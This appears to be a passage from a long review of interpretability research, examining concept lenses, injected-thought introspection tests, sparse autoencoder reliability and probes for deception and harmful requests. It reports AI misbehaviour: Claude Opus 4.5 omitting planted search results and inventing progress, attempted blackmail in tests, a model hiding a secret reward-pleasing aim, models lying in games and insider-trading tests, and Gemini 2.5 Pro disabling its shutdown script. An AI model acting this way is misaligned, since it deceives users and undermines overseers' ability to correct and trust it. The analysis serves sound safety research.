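One of the team's examples comes from the safety tests of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent told Claude to search for anything it was curious about, and Claude looked up recent research on interpretability. The agent returned made-up results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Claude didn't mention any of this and instead reported invented advances in interpretability.

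The lens's top words at a position inside the fake results included "fake", "injection", "false", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude left the results out because it had recognised a prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's input to manipulate it. When the user asked whether Claude had seen the results, the lens's top words changed to words like "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

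The recognition is believable, since "injection" and "poison" wouldn't normally come up in a story about a research team. But the list contains less evidence for it than the number of words suggests. Dehaene and Naccache point out that words in the J-space are often several aspects of one thing, and that the J-space seems to hold only one or two coherent ideas per layer, so "fake", "false" and "fraud" are best counted as one observation.

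The evidence that the recognition caused the omission is weaker, because the team doesn't report an intervention for this case, though they used a suitable one in the blackmail test. There, removing words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5's J-space raised attempted blackmail from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. A direct test here would be to remove the same kind of words and check whether Claude then passes on the bad news. Real search results with equally bad news would be a useful control, since a model might treat any shocking claim about its developer as suspect.

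Recognising a prompt injection also doesn't explain why Claude invented progress. A model that distrusts its search results could say so or report that it found nothing reliable. The published words don't show what led Claude to make up replacements.

### Adding a concept and asking about it

All of these comparisons depend on researchers interpreting activations correctly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by putting a known concept into the model and asking what it noticed. To get a vector for a word, he recorded the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for other words:

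$$\mathbf{v}_w = \mathbf{a}_w - \bar{\mathbf{a}}$$

He then told the model that he might have injected a "thought" into its activations, added the vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have learned of the concept by reading its own words.

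Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, around two thirds of the way through the model. With nothing injected, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result. The 20% is somewhat inflated because it comes from the layer and strength with the highest rate, but its difference from zero is far too large for that selection to explain.

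In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into the activations, the model denied having any injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The denial was false, since the concept was in the activations and clearly affected the text. Researchers look for this kind of mismatch in audits, but nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything.

The model's descriptions of an injection deserve less trust than its detection of one. Claude wrote that one concept seemed overly intense and stood out unnaturally, and Lindsey warns that such details may be made up. Claude also reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, which represent no known concept and were injected at a higher strength. The words it claimed to notice in those trials followed no pattern. A model may therefore detect that something is unusual but make up what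 it is.

### Simpler explanations

To check whether injecting a vector simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model didn't answer yes more often.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on experiments with 14 open models, argues that counting answers can miss the effect. Take a question such as whether the Earth is flat, and suppose that the logit for "yes" is 10 below the logit for "no". Raising it by 4 changes the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.25%, and nobody would notice. If a question about injected thoughts starts at only 2 below, the same shift raises the probability from 12% to 88%. (These numbers are invented.)

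In the open models, injections shifted the logits on factual questions towards "yes". The average shift was about the same on the question about injected thoughts, although individual models differed widely in both directions. Injections generally made models less sure of whichever answer they had favoured, and often pushed them towards "no" when the right answer to a factual question was yes.

Once a reply has begun with a yes, the model names the injected concept because the vector is still raising the probability of words connected with that concept. The post tested this by asking models about one word, such as "oceans", while injecting the vector for either that word or a very different one. No model said yes significantly more often when the injected word matched the one in the question.

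This explanation could also apply to Opus 4.1, which only has to become unsure enough to say "yes" in a fifth of its replies. Lindsey's unrelated questions don't rule this out if Claude was much surer of their answers. He did show that success doesn't depend on a tendency to talk about the concept. In one version of the prompt, Claude could name any concept it chose if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

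A later experiment by Gurnee and colleagues fits less well with the second half of the explanation, in which the active vector supplies the name. They began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and the model's most likely next word was "elephant". When they then added a concept's J-lens vector to the user's message but not to the reply, Claude named that concept in most trials. Adding the vector for "lightning", for example, made that word more likely at the point where Claude had to name the thought, but not earlier in the reply. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the experiment is evidence that a model can retrieve a concept from its earlier activations, not that it can tell when someone has inserted one.

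*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models can't reliably tell an altered activation from an altered input. If a strange sentence in the prompt triggers the same report as an injected vector, the model is probably detecting an anomaly without identifying its source. The paper also re-examined a task in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so the task didn't require introspection.

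Some newer tests don't use yes-or-no questions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports an experiment in which three open models, with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, had to say at which of ten tokens a concept had been injected. All three did better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, and a general tendency to say yes can't help with this task. Accuracy was low when the concept's word replaced a token in the text and nothing was injected, so the models weren't just picking out a word that didn't belong. But locating an unusual activation requires less than knowing what it represents.

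In a December 4 post, *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of such work. He repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. He also looked at models' tendency to deny having mental states, since a model with that habit will say no whatever is active inside it. He describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are commercial models that outsiders can't examine, so in his view the companies should show that their models are different.

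There is better evidence that a concept in the right form can appear in a model's report when the model is asked about it than that models can introspect in general. But even in Opus 4.1, with a strong vector at the best layer and a prompt that described what might happen, about four in five attempts failed. When the same model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave replies suggestive of introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

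### When an omission could be hiding

A model can only hide something it has access to. If a feature affects an answer but the model can't report that effect, leaving it out isn't concealment, just as Haiku wasn't concealing anything when it said it carried the 1. When Ahsan and Wallace increased the activation of a race feature in their clinical experiment, the models' written reasons didn't mention race. Nobody tested whether the models could have reported the feature's effect, so the omission doesn't show dishonesty.

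The same applies to Llama and Nicholas Carlini. Even if the cybersecurity neurons were responding to his name, they may have carried the association in a form that Llama couldn't put into words at that moment. Its correct guesses show that it could state the association when asked to guess. It may have been able to do so in the original conversation too, but the request itself may have made the association available, as the question about line length did for Sonnet 4.5.

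A model that fails to report a concept may still have access to it. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in his experiments, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. An auditor would first need to show that the model can report similar concepts under the same conditions, for example by injecting a few harmless ones. If the model names those but never the suspected one, concealment becomes a more serious possibility.

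The model with the secret aim of pleasing reward models is a better candidate. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the start of its replies and found "reward" and "bias" among the 25 highest-ranked words, even when the user had only asked for 17 times 23. The lens found neither word in a version without the secret aim, and the logit lens missed both words in the model that had it. So the concepts were present in a form that Claude models can usually report, but researchers had trained this model not to report them. The lens doesn't show what kept the words out of the model's answers.

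Gurnee and colleagues also point out that a misaligned habit could become so well practised that it runs outside the J-space. A model with such a habit could give a sincere but wrong account of its motives, as Haiku did when it explained its addition.

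## Tests of the features themselves

The comparisons so far assume that a feature corresponds to something the model uses and that its description is roughly right. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) guarantees neither. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing activations from a few features, and a set of features can do that well even if the model uses a different set. The descriptions are guesses that another language model generates from examples.

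### Repeating the training

An SAE starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If the features are facts about the model, a different seed should lead to the same features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that when Paulo and Belrose tried this on Llama 3 8B in 2025, only 30% of the features recurred from one run to another. In five of the models that Delisle and Tan studied themselves, 47% to 63% recurred.

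A feature counts as recurring if the other SAE has a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own, so the two directions can be up to about 45 degrees apart. This standard is loose, but two unrelated directions would almost never meet it by chance, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

A feature that doesn't recur can still represent something real. Two SAEs may divide the same material differently, as when a small SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one "San Francisco" feature and a large one had eleven. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 result by Gerasimov and colleagues that fits this explanation. The spaces covered by groups of features recurred far better than single features did. Still, a claim that a certain feature was active is partly a claim about one SAE, and a second SAE trained with another seed might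 not have that feature. Monitor's display of neurons avoids this problem because neurons are part of the model.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan found that a model's most important features were less likely than random ones to recur in another run, the opposite of what one would expect. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. In five of their ten models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random ones.

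This happens because some models write enormous values into a few of the numbers in an activation, often at the first token, where they help control attention. In the middle layers, a single direction can then account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE has to rebuild this direction accurately, because errors along it increase the training loss by far the most, but it can do so in many ways.

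Suppose an activation has three numbers and equals (60, 0, 0). One SAE could rebuild it with a single feature, (1, 0, 0), at strength 60. A second could use (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) at strength 50 each, since their second numbers cancel. A third could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), also at strength 50 each. All three SAEs rebuild the activation exactly, but each feature in the second has a cosine of only 0.36 with each feature in the third, so none of these features counts as recurring.

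If a researcher sets the feature (0.6, 0.8, 0) to zero, the reconstruction becomes (30, −40, 0). The original activation was 0 in the second coordinate, so the −40 is an error. The model's predictions get worse and the feature looks important, although much of the damage comes from its partner feature, which it no longer cancels. Delisle and Tan checked this in four models by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction. This alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

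A TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, so it does not favor one feature over a cancelling pair. A penalty on total strength favors the single feature, because the penalty is 60 for the single feature and 100 for the pair. The table shows how many of the 50 most important features recurred with each design.

| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | TopK | JumpReLU | Penalty on strength |
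|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6% | 32% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56% | 61% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90% | 75% | 95% |

This result is awkward because setting a feature to zero has provided some of the best evidence in this field that a concept affects an answer. It threatens some earlier experiments more than others. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used a penalty on strength, and Gemma 2, the subject of the main work on known and unknown names, is among the least affected models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the large values occur almost entirely at the first token. Without that token, the dominant direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3%, so features at a person's name should be much safer to interpret than features added up over a whole conversation.

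### What an SAE fails to rebuild

Massive activations also make SAEs look more complete than they are. Let *U* be the fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, and let *w* be the dominant direction's share of the variance. Then

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and dividing *U* for the total by 1 − *w* gives approximately *U* for the rest. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance. But nearly everything specific to the text lies outside the dominant direction, and there the SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained.

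The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%, and it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by as much as a third. But the recurrence rate over all features hardly changed, so massive activations explain which features look important but not why so many features depend on the seed.

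These SAEs were small, with four times as many features as the activation has numbers, and were trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Public SAEs do better. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about twice the reported share. In other collections, scaling the activations before training substantially reduces the problem.

### A comparison with chance

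If SAE features capture a model's concepts, other ways of finding a concept should lead to the same features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. The test covered 950 concepts, four ways of making the vectors and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Shukla decomposed each vector into SAE features and checked whether the concept's feature was among the top 20. For each of the 20 combinations of method and layer, it was there in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance.

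The two methods clearly don't find the same thing, and a researcher who has only one of them can't tell whether to trust it. But this doesn't show that the SAE features are wrong. A steering vector can change the output by making certain words more likely, without matching the model's own representation of the concept, and Shukla's title favours this explanation. The feature's description could also be wrong, in which case the test looked for the wrong feature.

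### What a description leaves out

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed the difficulty of interpreting weak activations among the known flaws of SAEs. They also listed feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate on some examples because a more specific one activates instead. A reader who sees that the general feature is inactive may wrongly conclude that the concept is absent.

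Smith and colleagues also criticized the usual way of scoring descriptions, which averages over features. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features. Ten of them fire on half of all tokens and have meaningless descriptions, while the other 9,990 fire on one token in 100,000 and have perfect ones. The average score is 99.9%, but an average token activates five of the meaningless features and only 0.1 of the others, so nearly all the descriptions a reader sees for a given prompt are meaningless. They recommend weighting each score by how often the feature fires.

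Even a perfect summary of the passages would describe only what makes a feature fire. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to find out what the feature does by examining the model's weights, without running any text. They treat a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector **w**ᵢ reads from the activation and decides whether the feature fires, and the decoder direction **d**ᵢ is what the feature adds when it does. Comparing each with the model's own vectors for words gives two lists of scores:

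$$\mathbf{s}^{\text{in}}_i = W_E\,\mathbf{w}_i \qquad\qquad \mathbf{s}^{\text{out}}_i = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here *W*ᴱ contains the vector that the model looks up for each input token, and *W*ᵤ turns an activation into a score for each output token. The words with the highest scores on the left tend to activate the feature, and the words with the highest scores on the right are those the feature makes more likely.

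The passages that activate a feature and the words it promotes can suggest different descriptions of it. Suppose a feature fires on passages about computer security, its decoder direction is (0.2, 0.9), and the output vectors for "security" and "sorry" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we ignore normalisation, the feature raises the score of "security" by 0.2 and that of "sorry" by 0.9. A description based on the passages would be "computer security", even though the feature's main effect would be to start an apology.

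Liu and Deng classed a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring words were similar in spelling and meaning and the scores were concentrated on a few words. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". By this standard, about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models are semantic on the output side. They chose the cut-offs themselves, so the exact fraction means little. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features mostly recognise input words and have almost no clear effect on output words, while more than half of the features in the last layer have a clear effect.

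To test these predictions in a running model, they took 100 semantic features per layer and set each one to zero on the prompt where it fired most. They recorded the change in the logit of the word that the weights linked most closely to that feature. As a control, they removed a non-semantic feature of the same size that was active at the same token. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

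This improves on labels from passages, because a feature's effect on a word follows from numbers that anyone can check. It doesn't solve the problem of weak firing, since the team tested each feature on its strongest prompt. It also leaves most features without a description. Some of those probably affect attention, by changing which earlier tokens the current one attends to or how much later tokens attend to it. Liu and Deng calculate this effect too, but only for the next layer. It matters for questions about people, because raising the unknown-name feature in Gemma reduced the attention that brings facts about a person to the answer, and a list of promoted words would not show that.

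### Features that come from the data

A description can also be accurate for a feature that the model doesn't use. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, Heimersheim imagines training an SAE on the activations of a model as it plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. The SAE finds a feature that fires on every case of strategic deception in those games. The model has no such feature, and its deception comes from a more general feature for power dynamics. The activations in those cases happen to lie in a similar direction, so a feature for them helps the SAE compress its data.

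Someone who uses this feature to watch for deception elsewhere will miss deception in an office or a negotiation, which also comes from "power dynamics" but is represented by a different direction. The description would still look right on every game transcript, including those the SAE wasn't trained on.

Heimersheim objects to features that exist only because a concept is common in the SAE's training data. The objection doesn't cover features that are missing because the training text never mentions the concept, as happened with SAEs for the model that secretly tried to please reward models. As a test, Heimersheim proposes mixing five real features with five invented ones and asking whether anyone can pick out the real ones without the dataset. Liu and Deng's work is a partial answer for features that clearly affect particular words, since an arbitrary direction would rarely promote ten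 related words. A feature for strategic deception is unlikely to have such a simple effect.

Heimersheim presents this hypothetical example as a worry, not a finding. If the worry is correct, features labelled "deception" should sometimes be inactive while a model deceives.

### Deception features in a game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models a made-up transcript of a game based on Secret Hitler, in which each player's team is secret. The model plays the leader of the Fascist team. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know its team. It can tell the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. A rule forbids lying, but the next president can pardon anyone who breaks it.

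Every model lied at least once in its 2 to 30 games. This is only weak evidence that the models lie often, because a model that lies in a fifth of its games has an 89% chance of lying at least once in 10 games. The lies still gave the team clear cases in which to examine the features.

In a Gemma model, four features with descriptions such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down. In a snails-and-slugs version of the game, the model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked.

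These results fit Heimersheim's explanation that the lie comes from features about winning, teams or power. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the feature descriptions are wrong or too broad. A feature for "misinformation in news contexts" would not be expected to fire in a board game. The one active feature is also weak evidence, because the game is about secrecy and the feature might fire just as strongly when the model tells the truth. A version in which the model is on the honest team and truthfully says so would test this.

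The lie may also not be deception in the relevant sense, because bluffing is part of the game and the model may be playing a character. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, compare several accounts of model behaviour as role-play. In one of them, only the character intends to deceive, just as an actor who plays the Joker doesn't share the Joker's intentions. But this wouldn't clearly explain why the features didn't activate. According to another account, the persona selection view, models play characters by using internal representations of the characters' mental states, so a model that plays a liar should represent lying. Berger and Dung name this kind of ambiguity as one of two obstacles to testing role-play accounts.

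DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The inactive features were in Gemma and the failed steering was in Llama, so neither model shows the complete pattern. In a separate test on insider trading, features did distinguish responses that made an illegal trade from refusals. The features that did this best were about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation and code for executing trades. These subjects are all related to placing an order, so the features would separate the two groups even if the model represented nothing as dishonest.

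### Deception features and claims of experience

In another experiment, described in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing and feed its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. In each trial, they steered two to four features related to deception or role-play. The model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials when they turned these features down, and in 16% when they turned them up.

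If claims of experience were an act, more role-play should produce more of them. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the result, taken at face value, means the denials may be the act. To support this, they steered the same features while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. They don't claim that the model is conscious.

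One of the features they used is described as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues included a feature with the same description, in the same model, among those they turned down and up without stopping a single kind of lie. A feature that controlled honesty in general should have affected a plain false statement about the model's own team. The settings differ in many ways, but together the two results make it hard to interpret the feature as a general control for honesty.

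Companies train chat models to deny being conscious, and turning these features down may simply weaken the effect of that training. Berg and colleagues argue against this because the same steering didn't make the model more likely to produce violent, sexual or other disallowed content. That rules out a general loss of training, but denials of consciousness could depend on different features from refusals of such requests. Berg and colleagues concede they can't exclude a partial effect of this kind. They also note a model could imitate human writing about experience without representing it as role-play, in which case turning down role-play features would leave the imitation intact.

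The effect might also come from the features' subject matter. When the researchers amplified the deception features, one reply was "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". This is a denial, but it is also about illusion and pretence, the subject the researchers had amplified. Liu and Deng's method could help by showing whether the features directly promote words such as "illusion", "machine" or "no".

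A bias towards "yes" is less likely, because turning the features down produced no claims of experience after prompts about Roman history or about consciousness as an idea. It remains possible if the model denied experience much more firmly after those prompts, since a shift towards "yes" might then not change the answer, just as it might not on a question about whether the Earth is flat. The TruthfulQA result compares two steered versions of the model with each other, so amplification may have made the model worse without suppression making it more honest. A model can also repeat a misconception without deceiving anyone.

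*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) approaches the same question with classifiers instead of steering. The classifiers estimate from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. System prompts that told the models to answer "yes" or "no" changed their answers almost completely. The classifier's estimates changed much less, with probabilities below 0.25 for statements that the model is sentient and above 0.7 for denials. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model Berg and colleagues steered.

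This is evidence against the idea that the denials are an act, but training to deny consciousness could also have changed what the model represents as true. A more direct test would be to run the classifier after the self-referential prompt with the deception features turned down. If the model answered yes while the classifier still indicated no, the steering would have changed the model's answer but not what it represents as true.

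### Simple probes and concepts without a feature

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical task. Smith and colleagues chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous question. The test data used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

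One study compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B for detecting harmful requests. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The probe reached 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on kinds of request that were not in that data. The best single SAE feature did not separate even the training examples well. Combinations of about 20 features did, but they performed clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds of request. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

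Some of the missing information was lost in the SAE's reconstructions, so an auditor who reads only the features would not see it. A probe trained on the reconstructions did 0.04 to 0.05 worse on the new requests than one trained on the original activations.

Harmful intent may therefore have no feature of its own. The model might not treat it as one concept, in which case the probe might be combining many smaller ones. Or the model might represent it clearly, but the SAE might have failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues think there are several causes, and say the probe's success on new data would be surprising if harmful intent were only a vague label.

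Some concepts could lack a feature for a more basic reason. The sentences "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same concepts, so a plain list of active features can't distinguish them. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out that each pairing of a word and a grammatical role could have its own feature, but natural language would need far too many. They propose that models use a fixed rule to combine a vector for the word with a vector for the role. On simple sentences with 77 occupations and five verbs, this rule accounted for more than 60% of the variance in three language models.

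The same difficulty applies to facts about people. Features for a name and for cybersecurity could both be active whether the person works in the field, writes about someone who does, or was the victim of a hack, so the list of features can't be used to tell these cases apart.

Results on other tasks agree with Google DeepMind's. *AxBench* compared methods for detecting and steering known concepts in Gemma 2. The difference between average activations with and without the concept was among the best detectors, and prompting was the best way to steer the model. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results in favour of SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked for a strong alternative.

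Features and probes perform more similarly on names. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino searched a newer model, Qwen 3.6 27B, for features that separate known from unknown names. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a simple probe, a difference within the margin of error. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, as it was in Gemma. Features for familiarity therefore aren't limited to one older model, although finding them didn't require an SAE.

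### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Later in 2025, after giving SAE research a lower priority, Google DeepMind's team also gave up the larger aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would choose objective tasks connected to safety and use whichever method worked. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team regrets judging SAEs in 2024 by how well they rebuilt activations with few features. Delisle and Tan's results are another reason to distrust that measure.

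The team needed no internal evidence to investigate one of its examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and when the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Someone who started with the features might have found one labelled "self-preservation" and accepted that as the explanation.

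### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues reply that these negative results all involve concepts that the researcher named in advance. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher can't say beforehand that it will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline. An SAE supplies thousands of candidates, and the answer may turn out to be surprise. To train a probe for surprise, the researcher would have to think of it first.

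Google DeepMind's own experience supports this. When Smith and colleagues looked for features that separated harmful from harmless requests, one of the best detected question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data before running the main comparison, so the probe's success partly depended on an SAE. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also grants that SAEs are powerful for unsupervised discovery.

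SAEs may not be necessary even for this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods matched SAEs at finding misleading patterns and poor data. One such method is to train a probe and read the passages that activate it most. This requires some labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, but no guess about what separates them.

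### One person and one answer

The discovery defence applies to a first look at a puzzling answer. If nobody knows why Llama ranks 9.11 above 9.8, a list of active concepts can suggest that Bible verses are involved, and researchers can then test that idea on many questions. Peng and colleagues' examples all allow such a test. For instance, researchers can check whether a concept that seems to predict clicks also predicts them for new headlines.

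Once the claim is that Llama associates Nicholas Carlini with cybersecurity, the concept is known, and the question is whether it applies to his name. In Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, SAEs did no better than simple probes on this kind of task. One of the 113 tasks was to tell whether a name belonged to a basketball player.

An experimenter could easily build a probe for security researchers by collecting names that the model identifies correctly, half from computer security and half from other fields, then training the probe on some and testing it on the rest. The experimenter would then apply the probe to Carlini and to invented names. Suppose Carlini is equally likely to belong to any of eight fields, and the probe detects 90% of security researchers and wrongly flags 5% of other people. A positive result would raise the probability that he belongs with the security researchers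 from 12.5% to 72%.

The false alarm rate for a display of active features is unknown. If a group of units about cybersecurity appeared for 90% of security researchers but also for 50% of people in other fields, seeing such a group for Carlini would raise the probability that he is a security researcher to only about 20%. The 50% figure is plausible given how many units fire by chance.
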